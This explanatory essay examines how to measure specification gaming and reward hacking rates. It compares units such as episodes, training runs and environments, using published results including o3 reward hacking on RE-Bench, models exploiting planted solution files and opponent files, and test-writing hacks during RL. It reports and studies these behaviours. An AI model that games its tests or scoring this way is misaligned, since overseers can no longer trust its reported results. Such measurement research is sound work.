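# Choosing the unit for a specification gaming base rate

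## What is a specification gaming base rate, and why is a list of cases not enough?

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores highly on a stated objective but is not what the objective's designer intended. Researchers have reported it since the 1980s, in simulated creatures that evolve under a scoring rule, in programs that learn to play video games and, more recently, in language models that write code. People who work on language models mostly call it reward hacking, though some use that term only for cases that arise during training.

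A specification gaming base rate is the number of cases of gaming divided by the number of units in which somebody could have found one. Researchers have collected plenty of cases, but it is much less clear which unit to count. A unit could be one attempt at a task, one training run, one task environment, one scoring rule or some amount of search, and the same evidence gives very different rates depending on the choice.

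The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent the company trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people who play the game try to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points only for hitting targets along the way, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing well enough. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players. An exploit is a particular way, like this one, of scoring highly without doing what the designer wanted.

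*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under an evaluation function. The circling boat meets both conditions. Running aground and scoring nothing is also unintended, but it is an ordinary failure because the score is low. Winning by an odd racing line scores highly but isn't gaming, because the boat's designers would be very happy with it.

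The score is usually easy to check because somebody wrote the scoring rule down, but it is harder to check whether a solution is what the designers intended. In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare two surprising solutions. One is Move 37, a pivotal move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and that human experts had not expected. In the other, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. The DeepMind researchers place both solutions on a single spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to separate the good surprises from the bad.

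Sometimes nobody can tell from a single attempt whether a model gamed the specification. In one test that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a language model plays a customer service agent instructed to share a rating link at the end of each conversation. A model that favours high ratings would omit the link more often when the customer is angry. One missing link isn't enough to show gaming, so the researchers subtract the omission rate for friendly customers from the rate for belligerent ones and treat any negative result as zero. This gives them a gaming rate, but no one can identify the particular conversations in which the gaming happened.

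### How an optimizer comes upon an exploit

An optimizer is any procedure that searches for high-scoring behaviour. Three families of them matter here, and they search in rather different ways.

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidates, such as controllers for a legged robot. It copies them with random changes, scores each one with a formula called a fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the high scorers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a fitness function that measures how far the robot walks before it falls. Researchers hope that the offspring of good walkers will walk further still, but the algorithm selects only for the measured distance.

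Reinforcement learning usually trains a single agent, whereas evolution works on a population. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. The CoastRunners agent learned this way. If early exploration takes such an agent past a cluster of targets that keep reappearing, the points it collects there make it more likely to return.

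Reinforcement learning on a language model starts with a model that can already produce text. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, or works through a longer task with tools. Something then scores the result, such as a program that runs unit tests or a second model trained to predict what human raters would prefer. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that scored well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that passing tests and high user ratings are only stand-ins for working code and helpful conversations. Many of the published figures on language models describe a model after this training, when researchers give it new tasks and watch what it does, whereas in the evolutionary stories the exploit typically turns up during the search itself.

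### Two catalogs without denominators

Many of the familiar cases sit in two collections, and the way in which people compiled them limits what anyone can compute from them.

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, the field that runs evolutionary processes inside computers. They received 90 submissions and selected from these to make a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes. They sort the anecdotes into four groups: fitness functions that did not express what the experimenter wanted, bugs that evolution exploited, results that went beyond what the experimenter thought possible, and results that resembled biology. Most of the gaming cases are in the first two groups. The other two consist largely of surprises that the experimenters welcomed, so 32 is too high a count of the gaming cases in the collection.

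The number of cases Lehman and colleagues collected is far too low as a count of what happened in the field. For a case to be included, an experimenter had to notice the odd behaviour, remember it (sometimes for decades), read the right mailing list and write the story up well enough for the organizers to pick it. Otherwise, Lehman and colleagues say, researchers treat the episode as an obstacle, fix the bug and refocus the experiment, and the story survives, if at all, as something to tell at a conference. Most such results never reached print. The collection also leaves out uneventful experiments, even from a laboratory with twenty years of evolutionary runs that did what their designers wanted, because the call asked only for surprises.

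The DeepMind list has a wider scope but the same gap. Victoria Krakovna began it in 2018 by merging several existing lists, and invited anyone to submit examples through a web form. Her announcement, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, requires that a solution literally satisfy the objective but fail to solve the problem as the designer meant it. She admits that the category is somewhat vague, and says she wants behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues put the number of examples at around 60. A copy of the spreadsheet stored in April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, and the latest dated work among them is from 2021. The list's slow growth reflects how often people submitted cases and how often someone added them, not how often gaming occurred.

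The spreadsheet has columns for a title, a description, a video, the authors, the original source and the person who supplied the case, but none for the number of runs or attempts. A few descriptions give a rough frequency, but not the number of runs needed to calculate a rate. For example, agents in a hide-and-seek game learned "in rare cases" to run away endlessly with a box, and an agent trained inside a learned model of the game Doom found a way to stop monsters shooting "in some rollouts".

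The rows also represent different sorts of things. The hide-and-seek entry puts four exploits in one row, while a single 2018 paper on Atari games accounts for three rows, one for each game in which an agent exploited a faulty reward model. Another row describes a general tendency of planning algorithms to exploit the worst parts of their learned models, rather than a single incident. The two catalogs also overlap. Of the 62 entries, 14 cite Lehman and colleagues as their source, so adding the catalogs together would count those cases twice. The share of evolutionary cases in the spreadsheet is also partly a result of someone having written to the evolution mailing lists.

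Krakovna and colleagues write that specification gaming behaviours are common and mention their 60 or so examples in the same sentence. Lehman and colleagues take the diversity of their anecdotes as a sign of how common and widespread such surprises are. "Widespread" seems fair, since the cases come from many laboratories, tasks and algorithms, but they don't show that the behaviour is common. Sixty cases in 600 projects would be a rate of one in ten, and sixty in 600,000 would be one in ten thousand. The catalogs are equally consistent with both rates. Neither group set out to estimate a frequency, and a few good examples are enough to warn designers that a sensible-looking objective can go wrong.

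Work on language models is better in that it often reports percentages, but those percentages have different denominators. According to Rogero's overview, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode. The overview also includes an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor of 731 attempts by another Claude model at a set of programming problems. The auditing model judged that 63 percent of the *successful* solutions came from looking up a known answer. If half of the attempts had succeeded, that would be about 32 percent of all attempts. A third figure in the overview, nearly 2 percent for severe misconduct by coding agents, comes from transcripts of real coding sessions with users. Charting 80, 63 and 2 together would be meaningless without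 the denominators, and the tasks and definitions also differ.

### Five things to divide by

Five units are plausible candidates.

An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. For the boat, it is one play of the game. For evolution, it is one evaluation of one candidate, and for a language model, it is one response or one worked task, which researchers call a rollout.

A training run is one execution of an optimizer from start to finish, with one random seed (the number that determines its chance events). A run usually contains many episodes. For example, an evolutionary run with 100 candidates and 500 generations contains 50,000 episodes if the algorithm evaluates every candidate once per generation.

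An environment is the task together with the world or simulator in which the optimizer attempts it. Runs and environments do not nest neatly. A run may use a single environment, as when an agent learns one game, or thousands, as when a developer trains a language model on a large collection of programming problems. Experimenters also often repeat many runs in one environment.

A reward specification is the rule, program or trained model that assigns the score. One specification can serve many environments. For example, "all the unit tests pass" can score any programming problem that comes with tests. The line between specification and environment is also blurry. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulator. This could count as a bad environment or a bad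 specification. They use "task specification" broadly, to cover both the reward and the choice of training environment.

Optimization pressure, the last candidate, is how hard the optimizer has searched or selected. It accumulates, while the other four candidates are separate items that can be counted. The simplest measure is the number of evaluations so far. Other measures are bits of selection, where picking the better of two equally likely options is one bit, and KL divergence, which measures how far a trained model's output distribution has moved from that of the model it started from. Two runs of equal length can apply very different amounts of pressure.

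### The boat, counted five ways

OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games, so it is a convenient case for trying out the units. The company's account doesn't include the number of games, runs or episodes, so all the figures in the example below are invented.

Suppose a laboratory trains agents on 20 racing games, with 10 runs per game and 10,000 episodes per run, for a total of 200 runs and 2 million episodes. Every run uses the same reward rule, which is to reward the agent with the game's own points. In 6 of the 10 CoastRunners runs, the boat starts circling in the lagoon halfway through training and circles in every episode from then on. In the other 4 runs the boat learns to race, and nothing goes wrong in the other 19 games.

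| Unit | What goes on top | Fraction | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode | Episodes in which the boat circles | 30,000 of 2,000,000 | 1.5 percent |
| Training run | Runs in which circling ever appears | 6 of 200 | 3 percent |
| Environment | Games in which any run produces circling | 1 of 20 | 5 percent |
| Reward specification | Scoring rules under which any run produces circling | 1 of 1 | 100 percent |
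| Optimization pressure | First appearances of circling, per evaluation | 6 in 2,000,000 | 3 per million |

The choice of unit changes the numerator as well as the denominator. The same events count as 30,000 cases, 6 cases or 1 case depending on the unit, so collecting cases first and choosing a denominator afterwards doesn't work. The last row gives a rate of discovery, which is closer to accidents per million miles than to the percentage of drivers who have accidents.

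The 100 percent is also disputable, because it treats "use the game's own points" as one specification. Each game has its own points system, so someone who counts those separately has 20 specifications and a rate of 5 percent. The scope of the count matters just as much. A researcher who looked only at CoastRunners would report 30 percent of episodes and 60 percent of runs from the same log files, while the spreadsheet would record all of this in a single row.

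## What does a rate per episode measure?

A rate per episode is the share of attempts in which somebody found gaming. In the boat-racing example it was 1.5 percent, averaged over different agents, stages of training and games. No agent there games 1.5 percent of the time, because six agents always circle once they have started and the other 194 never do.

The rate has a clearer meaning when those things stay fixed. Researchers call the rule by which an agent picks its actions a policy. For a language model, the policy is the trained model together with its settings and the software that gives it tools. Suppose researchers freeze one policy and test it on K tasks. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the policy games task k in a single attempt, and let $w_k$ be the share of attempts that go to task k. The expected rate per episode is then

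$$r = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_Kp_K.$$

Each p depends on the policy and the task, but whoever puts the test together sets the weights. By changing only the weights, a tester can move r anywhere between the smallest and largest p without any change in the model's behavior on any task.

### One model on different tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports tests of an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, and RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks. METR calls each attempt a "run", but these are episodes, because no training takes place. o3 reward hacked in 0.7 percent of its attempts on HCAST and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) puts METR's RE-Bench figure at 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every attempt.

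So the same model has a rate of 0.7, 30 or 100 percent, depending on the tasks. A test with equal numbers of HCAST and RE-Bench attempts would give about 15 percent, and one with nine HCAST attempts for every RE-Bench attempt about 3.6 percent. METR suggests that o3 gamed RE-Bench more because it could see the entire scoring function there, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to consider doing so. The harder tasks or different supporting software could also have contributed.

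Some of the gap may come from METR's use of different detection methods on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, staff inspected suspiciously high scores, then read every attempt in the three task families where they had found gaming. The second pass found many more cases, because many attempts at gaming had failed without producing high scores. HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, which rules out a search for impossible scores, so METR had another language model flag suspicious transcripts for staff to review. When METR tried both methods on an older Claude model's RE-Bench attempts, the high-score search found three cases and the monitoring model found four, with only two in common. The HCAST figure is therefore probably too low. But most of the gap is probably real, because to explain all of it the monitor would have had to miss more than forty cases for each one it caught, and it caught four of the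 five known cases in that comparison.

METR's numerator also includes failed attempts, whereas the definition that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use requires a high score. In one programming task, o3 often wrongly assumed that the answers were somewhere in its files and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking, though it conceded that it is unclear whether trying to read answers that don't exist is cheating. Under the stricter definition, those episodes would not count unless they scored highly for some other reason.

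The weights can even reverse the order of two models. Roth and colleagues planted exploits in text-based games and had software record when a model used one, which removes much of the detection problem. There are four kinds of exploit: a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, a file that reveals an opponent's instructions, and a file that lets the model alter what the opponent sees. The rates, in that order, are 29.1, 35, 0 and 0 percent for o3, and 1.8, 40, 31.4 and 2.9 percent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The published leaderboard gives each kind of exploit equal weight, which puts o3 at 16 percent and Kimi at 19 percent. But the benchmark has 13 environments with a solution file, 5 with a bug and 8 with each of the opponent files. Weighting by the number of environments puts o3 at 16.3 percent and Kimi at 14.6 percent.

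### How much does reasoning training raise the rate?

Comparing two models on the same tasks gives each task the same weight for both models, which may make the comparison safer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models in which developers had made the second model from the first by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair, the second model gamed more. The relative increase ranged from 32 to 170 percent, so a model that started at 10 percent would end up between 13.2 and 27 percent. The 32 percent comes from a pair of OLMo models, where the first model had already learned from reasoning written out by other reasoning models. The smallest increase among the other three pairs is 56 percent, for DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

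These comparisons still depend on the task mix. Of the eight settings, the researchers class three as coding tasks and five as non-coding. Gaming rose by an average of 43 percent in the non-coding settings and 301 percent in the coding settings. Averaging the increases with equal weight for each setting gives about 140 percent. Pooling all the attempts and then comparing the totals gives something else, because a setting in which the first model rarely gamed adds little to the starting total. In symbols, if $g_k$ is the relative increase on task k, the increase in the pooled rate is

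$$g = \frac{\sum_k w_kp_kg_k}{\sum_k w_kp_k},$$

so each task counts in proportion to its share of attempts multiplied by its starting rate.

The table below applies the two published increases to invented starting rates of 20 percent for every non-coding setting and 5 percent for every coding setting.

| Share of attempts on coding | Rate before training | Rate after training | Relative increase |
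|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 percent | 28.6 percent | 43 percent |
| Three in eight | 14.4 percent | 25.4 percent | 77 percent |
| Four in five | 8 percent | 21.8 percent | 172 percent |
| All | 5 percent | 20.1 percent | 301 percent |

With these starting rates, the mix with the most coding has the lowest gaming rates and by far the largest increase. A developer who wants to know how reasoning training will affect a coding assistant should therefore look at the coding figure, and someone who runs a customer service line should look at the other one. The average over eight settings is of little use to either of them.

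Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a far larger increase for a closely related pair of models. The benchmark tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with file access, such as searching server logs or building a small prediction model. DeepSeek-V3 gamed 0.6 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9 percent, a 23-fold difference. The two comparisons don't contradict each other, because R1-Zero isn't the same model as R1, and Thaman notes that V3 and R1-Zero differ in their whole post-training process. The tasks also differ in an important way, since Thaman's always have an honest solution, while in the three coding settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues a model can't get full marks honestly, because one unit test expects a wrong answer or one task file is empty.

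The rate can rise without a model becoming more likely to game when it can. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that the models without reasoning training sometimes made too little progress for gaming to be possible, particularly in the setting with the empty file. Suppose a model gets far enough to use an exploit in 30 percent of attempts and uses it in half of those, for a gaming rate of 15 percent. If training makes the model more capable and it gets that far in 90 percent of attempts, the rate triples to 45 percent, even though the model still uses the exploit in only half of the attempts where it can.

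Percentages also differ in how many situations they cover. For the sales setting, in which a model can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, the researchers ran the same prompt 100 times. This measures well how often a model games that prompt, but gives little idea of what would happen with different sales emails. The two programming settings each use 80 different problems, so their rates cover more situations. Two other settings, customer service and the email assistant, contribute a difference between two conditions, so the average over all eight settings isn't strictly a share of episodes.

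### The same weights under different instructions

A language model's policy can change without further training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave six models a low and a high reasoning budget, and all six gamed more with the high one, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models in that group gamed at least as often with reasoning switched off as at any other reasoning level. When the researchers told models not to use the exploit they were testing for, gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but changed less in the programming settings.

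METR got a different result when it added instructions to one of its tasks. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to reward hack in most attempts. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a one-week replication posted on LessWrong, found that o3 gamed a training optimization task in 10 out of 10 attempts, according to a language-model judge. Clearer instructions didn't help there either, but an instruction more specific to the situation reduced the count to 3 out of 10. With only ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for that last rate is about 11 to 60 percent, so the evidence for a drop is fairly convincing, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

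A published rate therefore needs the prompt and the reasoning budget beside it, as well as the name of the model.

### Can episode rates rank learning algorithms?

The language-model figures above come from finished models. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) instead counted gaming during training, when the policy is still changing, across 15 environments and five reinforcement learning algorithms. The figures below are from the first version of the paper, dated July 2025. They retitled it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* when they revised it in January 2026.

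Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found gaming in 21.3 percent of them. The rate was 28.7 percent for Atari video games and 16.2 percent for MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control simulated bodies. Among the algorithms, A3C had the highest rate, at 26.4 percent, and SAC the lowest, at 17.8 percent. Shihab and colleagues attribute the difference to A3C's aggressive exploration and SAC's cautious updates. If that were right, a developer could reduce gaming by choosing a different algorithm.

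The study's design makes it hard to tell what its rate measures. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and 10 random seeds per combination make 750 training runs. The full dataset has 15,247 episodes, about 20 per run, and the experts labelled about 3 per run. Yet Shihab and colleagues report that gaming usually emerges between episodes 200 and 800. A run of 20 episodes would end before then, so the dataset must be a sample from much longer runs. The rate then depends on which episodes went into the sample. If an agent starts gaming at episode 500 of 1,000 and never stops, a sample from the whole run gives 50 percent, one from the first 400 episodes gives zero, and one from the last 400 gives 100 percent. Two algorithms that behave identically would get different rates if one contributed later episodes than the other.

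The mix of environments could also produce a gap between algorithms. Suppose every algorithm games 28.7 percent of its Atari episodes and 16.2 percent of its MuJoCo episodes. An algorithm with 82 percent of its labelled episodes from Atari would then score 26.4 percent, the published rate for A3C, and one with 13 percent from Atari would score 17.8 percent, the published rate for SAC. This is an extreme case, but some imbalance is plausible for SAC, because its standard form produces continuous actions, which suit MuJoCo's simulated joints better than Atari's joystick. A3C can handle both kinds of action, so the environment mix is a less likely explanation for its high rate.

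The researchers built three of the 15 environments, including one called Proxy Trap, specifically to elicit gaming. The paper's figures suggest that these three don't inflate the average. Atari had the highest rate of any group, so agents gamed the purpose-built environments less often than ordinary games such as Pong and Breakout. If every environment supplied the same number of labelled episodes, the purpose-built environments and the three simple navigation environments would together average about 18.5 percent, which is below the overall rate.

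This strange result may have to do with what counted as gaming. Shihab and colleagues had a panel define a "true objective" for each environment, such as energy efficiency for the MuJoCo tasks, and compared it with the reward that the agent was trained on. One of their categories is "objective misalignment", which includes a navigation agent taking inefficient paths, though an inefficient path is often just poor navigation. This category makes up 18.7 percent of the gaming the experts found, and without it the overall rate would be roughly 17 percent.

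So the study gives a rate for its own collection of episodes, but not a ranking of algorithms. A fair ranking would need the same number of episodes from every algorithm in each environment, taken at comparable stages of training. It would also need to account for how episodes from the same run tend to resemble each other. The paper includes a controlled experiment with 600 runs, but it varies the reward function rather than the algorithm.

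### Where an episode ends

So far, "episode" has meant one attempt, without a definition of where an attempt begins and ends. Roth and colleagues define two levels. A game is one play, which ends when the agent wins, loses or runs out of turns. A trajectory is one or more games in a row, during which the agent remembers everything from the earlier games.

For a game g, the indicator $H_g$ equals 1 if the agent used any planted exploit during that game and 0 if it didn't. For a trajectory of N games, the indicator H equals 1 if at least one of its games has $H_g = 1$:

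$$H = 1 \text{ if } H_{g_1} + H_{g_2} + \dots + H_{g_N} \geq 1, \text{ and } H = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If an agent plays ten trajectories of three games each and uses an exploit in four of the 30 games, the rate per game is 13 percent. The rate per trajectory is 40 percent if the four games belong to four different trajectories, and 20 percent if three of them belong to one trajectory and the fourth to another.

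If the rate per game is p, the rate per trajectory of N games lies between p and N times p (or 100 percent, whichever is smaller). If gaming occurred independently in each game with the same probability p, the trajectory rate would be $1-(1-p)^N$. With p at 5 percent, this gives 14 percent for three games and 40 percent for ten.

The games in a trajectory are far from independent, though. In one experiment, Roth and colleagues had three models each play 20 trajectories of ten Wordle games, with the answer hidden in a file. The models often played several games before they first used the file, and after that they nearly always used it again. A test with only one game per trajectory would miss many of these cases. A longer trajectory gives the model more chances to use the exploit and also lets it learn about the exploit, which raises the rate in later games.

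Roth and colleagues use both lengths in the same paper. Their task difficulty experiment uses trajectories of one game, so its hack rates are per game. Their leaderboard uses trajectories of three games, so its hack rates are per three games, while the win rates in the neighbouring columns are per game. The hack rates in the difficulty experiment and the leaderboard therefore have different units and can't be compared directly.

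Thaman's benchmark involves a similar choice. Models attempt 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven tasks, in which each task after the first needs the output of the one before. Counting each separate task and each chain once gives 75 attempts, so a single gamed attempt would be 1.3 percent, which is already above DeepSeek-V3's 0.6 percent. But the chains contain 140 tasks, which brings the total to 180. One gamed task out of 180 gives DeepSeek-V3's 0.6 percent, and 25 give R1-Zero's 13.9 percent. This suggests that the published rates count tasks within chains separately, although other totals would also fit the rounded percentages. If R1-Zero's 25 cases were spread over 25 different attempts, its rate out of 75 would be 33 percent.

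In its test of extra instructions, METR used a shorter window than any of these, counting only the attempts in which o3 described a plan to reward hack in its *first* output. This is quicker than waiting for each attempt to end, but it misses attempts in which the model starts honestly, gets stuck and then looks for a way to reward hack. It also counts plans that the model later abandons.

### What is an episode in evolution?

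Each candidate in an evolutionary algorithm's population has its own policy, so the algorithm has no single policy that a researcher can freeze and test. The algorithm typically evaluates each candidate only once. The 50,000 evaluations in a run with 100 candidates and 500 generations may therefore be single samples from 50,000 different policies, whereas 100 attempts by a finished language model all sample the same policy.

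Most of those candidates leave no descendants, so the rate depends on whether researchers count them. Suppose that in one generation 10 of the 100 candidates use an exploit, and that the algorithm breeds from the 20 highest scorers. The exploit scores well, so all 10 are probably among the 20. The gaming rate is then 10 percent of evaluated candidates but 50 percent of parents. If the highest scorer is one of the 10, a researcher who looks only at that candidate will find gaming in one case out of one.

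These counts measure different things. The rate among all evaluated candidates is closest to what Shihab and colleagues measured, since it covers everything the optimizer tried during the search. The result for the final winner is closer to METR's figure for o3, since it concerns the final product. Comparing 10 percent of candidates in an evolutionary run with 30 percent of attempts by o3 would mix the two kinds of measurement.

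Discarded candidates are also hard to classify, because the definition of gaming requires a high score. Among the walking robots that evolution selects for distance, one candidate topples forward and gains half a metre. That may be the best score in the third generation, when nothing can walk yet, but it would be among the worst in the 300th. A researcher who compares each candidate with others in its generation would count the early fall as gaming, while one who compares it with the final winner would call it an ordinary failure. Comparing with the winner would exclude most early cases, and with them much of the evidence about how gaming begins.

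Testing only the final winner avoids this, since there is one policy and it was selected for its high score. But many simulators are deterministic. If the winner's controller is also deterministic and always starts from the same position, it does the same thing every time, and its rate per episode can only be 0 or 100 percent. To get anything in between, the researcher has to vary the starting position or the terrain, and then the rate depends on how many episodes use each variation.

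## What does a rate per training run measure?

A rate per training run is the share of runs in which the optimizer adopted an exploit. In the boat-racing example, the rate was 3 percent. The gamed runs were easy to count because the boat never stopped circling once it started. In real runs, gaming may begin in a few episodes and then grow, level off or fade, so researchers have to decide how much gaming is enough to count a run as gamed.

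### How much gaming makes a gamed run?

Reinforcement learning on a language model proceeds in steps. In each step the model produces a batch of episodes, and the algorithm then updates the model. Let $H_t$ be the share of episodes in step t that contain gaming. For a threshold τ, the onset of gaming is the first step that reaches it:

$$t_\tau = \min\{t : H_t \geq \tau\}.$$

A run counts as gamed if it has an onset before training ends.

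Researchers choose very different thresholds. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) puts the onset of hacking at the step where more than 2 percent of episodes contain successful hacking. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses 50 percent to identify when hacking becomes dominant. EleutherAI, an AI research group, used 10 percent in one experiment and says it chose the figure arbitrarily.

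Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes some runs on which we can try these thresholds. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts model training, trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to write stories about an ancient forest. Part of the reward depended on whether the story contained a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. Each run used a different word and lasted 100 steps, with a batch size of 128.

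| Planted word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59 percent | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81 percent | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56 percent | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47 percent | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31 percent | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16 percent | More than 100 |

The "Tuesday" run ended with the word in 47.7 percent of stories, and the share was still climbing. It is the only one of the 6 runs that doesn't count as gamed with a 50 percent threshold, and all 6 count with a threshold of 10 or 2 percent. But the "whisper" run was above every threshold before training began, because forest stories tend to contain whispering, and the "forgotten" run started above 2 percent. Counting the runs in which training *produced* the behaviour therefore requires comparing each run with its own starting point.

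Low thresholds can also give false alarms when batches are small. Suppose a model games a constant 1 percent of its episodes throughout a run. In a step of 128 episodes, three cases exceed a 2 percent threshold, and chance produces three or more in about 14 percent of steps. Over 100 steps, the run would almost certainly cross the threshold at least once. Requiring the share to stay above the threshold for a while avoids this, and Prime Intellect's definition of "liftoff" includes such a condition.

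The length of the run matters as much as the threshold. In another set of experiments, Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same and varied how the visible part of the task was scored. The planted word appeared in half of the responses after 38, 47, 51, 58 and 77 steps in the five versions. If Prime Intellect had stopped every run at step 50, it would have counted 2 gamed runs out of 5. At step 60 it would have counted 4, and at step 100 all 5.

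Deng and colleagues record a run that never reaches the threshold as having its onset at its last step. This suits their purpose of comparing onset times, but it would mislead anyone who counted every run with an onset as gamed. One of their training recipes, with a learning rate less than half the usual one, probably consists entirely of such runs. Their two ways of predicting its onset both have an error of exactly zero, as one would expect if all ten runs ended without reaching 50 percent.

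The two definitions of onset also count different behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues count only successful hacking. Deng and colleagues also include some failed attempts, and some responses with a correct solution if the model wrote itself a test that accepts wrong answers. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for including failed attempts when training a monitor, since a model that deletes one failing test may still fail another. A run whose hacking attempts all fail could therefore cross a 2 percent threshold under Deng and colleagues' definition but stay at zero under MacDiarmid and colleagues' definition.

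### The chance of finding an exploit at all

An optimizer can't learn an exploit that it never tries. Let p be the probability that a single episode uses the exploit before training has reinforced it. If the episodes are independent, the probability that none of n episodes uses it is $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one discovery has the same form as the rate per trajectory:

$$P(\text{discovery}) = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

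The approximation holds when p is small. It depends only on np, the expected number of times the exploit would turn up. For an exploit with a p of one in a million, the formula gives the following.

| Episodes in the run | Probability of at least one discovery |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 percent |
| 100,000 | 9.5 percent |
| 1 million | 63 percent |
| 10 million | More than 99.99 percent |
| 100 million | Practically 100 percent |

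The same exploit in the same environment would be rare in a small experiment and almost unavoidable in a very large one. Of two laboratories with equally careless reward specifications, one could report that the exploit was discovered in 1 percent of its runs and the other in 100 percent.

Prime Intellect concludes from its word experiments that no level of rarity is safe, but the evidence supports this only for the range it tested. A run of 100 steps with 128 responses each has 12,800 responses, so an exploit with a probability of one in a million per response would have a 1.3 percent chance of appearing at least once. The starting share of 0.16 percent for "Tuesday" is also uncertain. All six starting shares in the table are multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests that the company measured them on 640 stories and that "Tuesday" appeared in one. The 95 percent confidence interval for one case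 in 640 is about 0.004 to 0.9 percent.

The independence assumption is rough, because an exploit may be easier to find in some runs than in others. Suppose the exploit is impossible in half of the runs, because of how they happen to start, and has a probability of two in a million per episode in the rest. The average is still one in a million, but with a million episodes per run only 43 percent of runs would find it, compared with 63 percent in the table. In evolution, candidates in one run descend from the same ancestors, so runs are likely to differ in this way. Differences between tasks within a run don't matter, because the expected number of discoveries still adds up across tasks.

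The probability can also change before the first discovery. Training on the intended task may lead the agent to the part of the environment that contains the exploit, or make the agent so consistent that it stops trying unusual things. In the Wordle trajectories that Roth and colleagues studied, several losses in a row could affect what the models tried next. The formula therefore works best as a rough guide to whether a run is large enough for a given exploit to matter.

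### Why a discovery may come to nothing

Finding an exploit once is only the start, because training has to make it more common. Whether that happens depends first of all on what the other episodes earned. Deng and colleagues trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt. If a response earns reward q, and the group has mean reward μ and standard deviation σ, the strength of the push towards that response is roughly

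$$a = \frac{q-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

In their programming tasks, code that runs earns 0.5 points, and code that passes the tests or fools the checker earns another 3. If one of 16 responses to a problem uses the exploit, the push it gets depends on the other 15. If all 15 run but fail, the exploit gets a push of 3.9. If 7 solve the problem honestly and 8 fail, the exploit and the honest solutions each get a push of 1.0. If all 15 solve the problem honestly, every response earns 3.5 points and the exploit gets no push.

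An easy task protects against gaming in that example because the exploit earns no more reward than doing the task honestly. In Prime Intellect's setup, the planted word earns a bonus on top of the reward for the visible task. Gaming took over quickly there when the visible task was nearly impossible, and also when it was so easy that the model got full marks from the start. It took over most slowly when the visible task was moderately hard and the model could still improve at it.

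The run may also end too soon. If "Tuesday" really appeared in one story out of 640, the model would have produced it within about 5 steps on average, yet the word had not reached half of the stories after 100 steps. At that rate, waiting for the first appearance can't account for much of the delay, although Prime Intellect attributes the slow progress of rare words to an early search phase. How well the word fitted the task may have mattered too. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as the colour of a leaf or the material of a key, whereas the model had to write quite different stories to include "Tuesday". "Copper" was also about twice as common at the start, and it reached 50 percent of stories in less than half the time.

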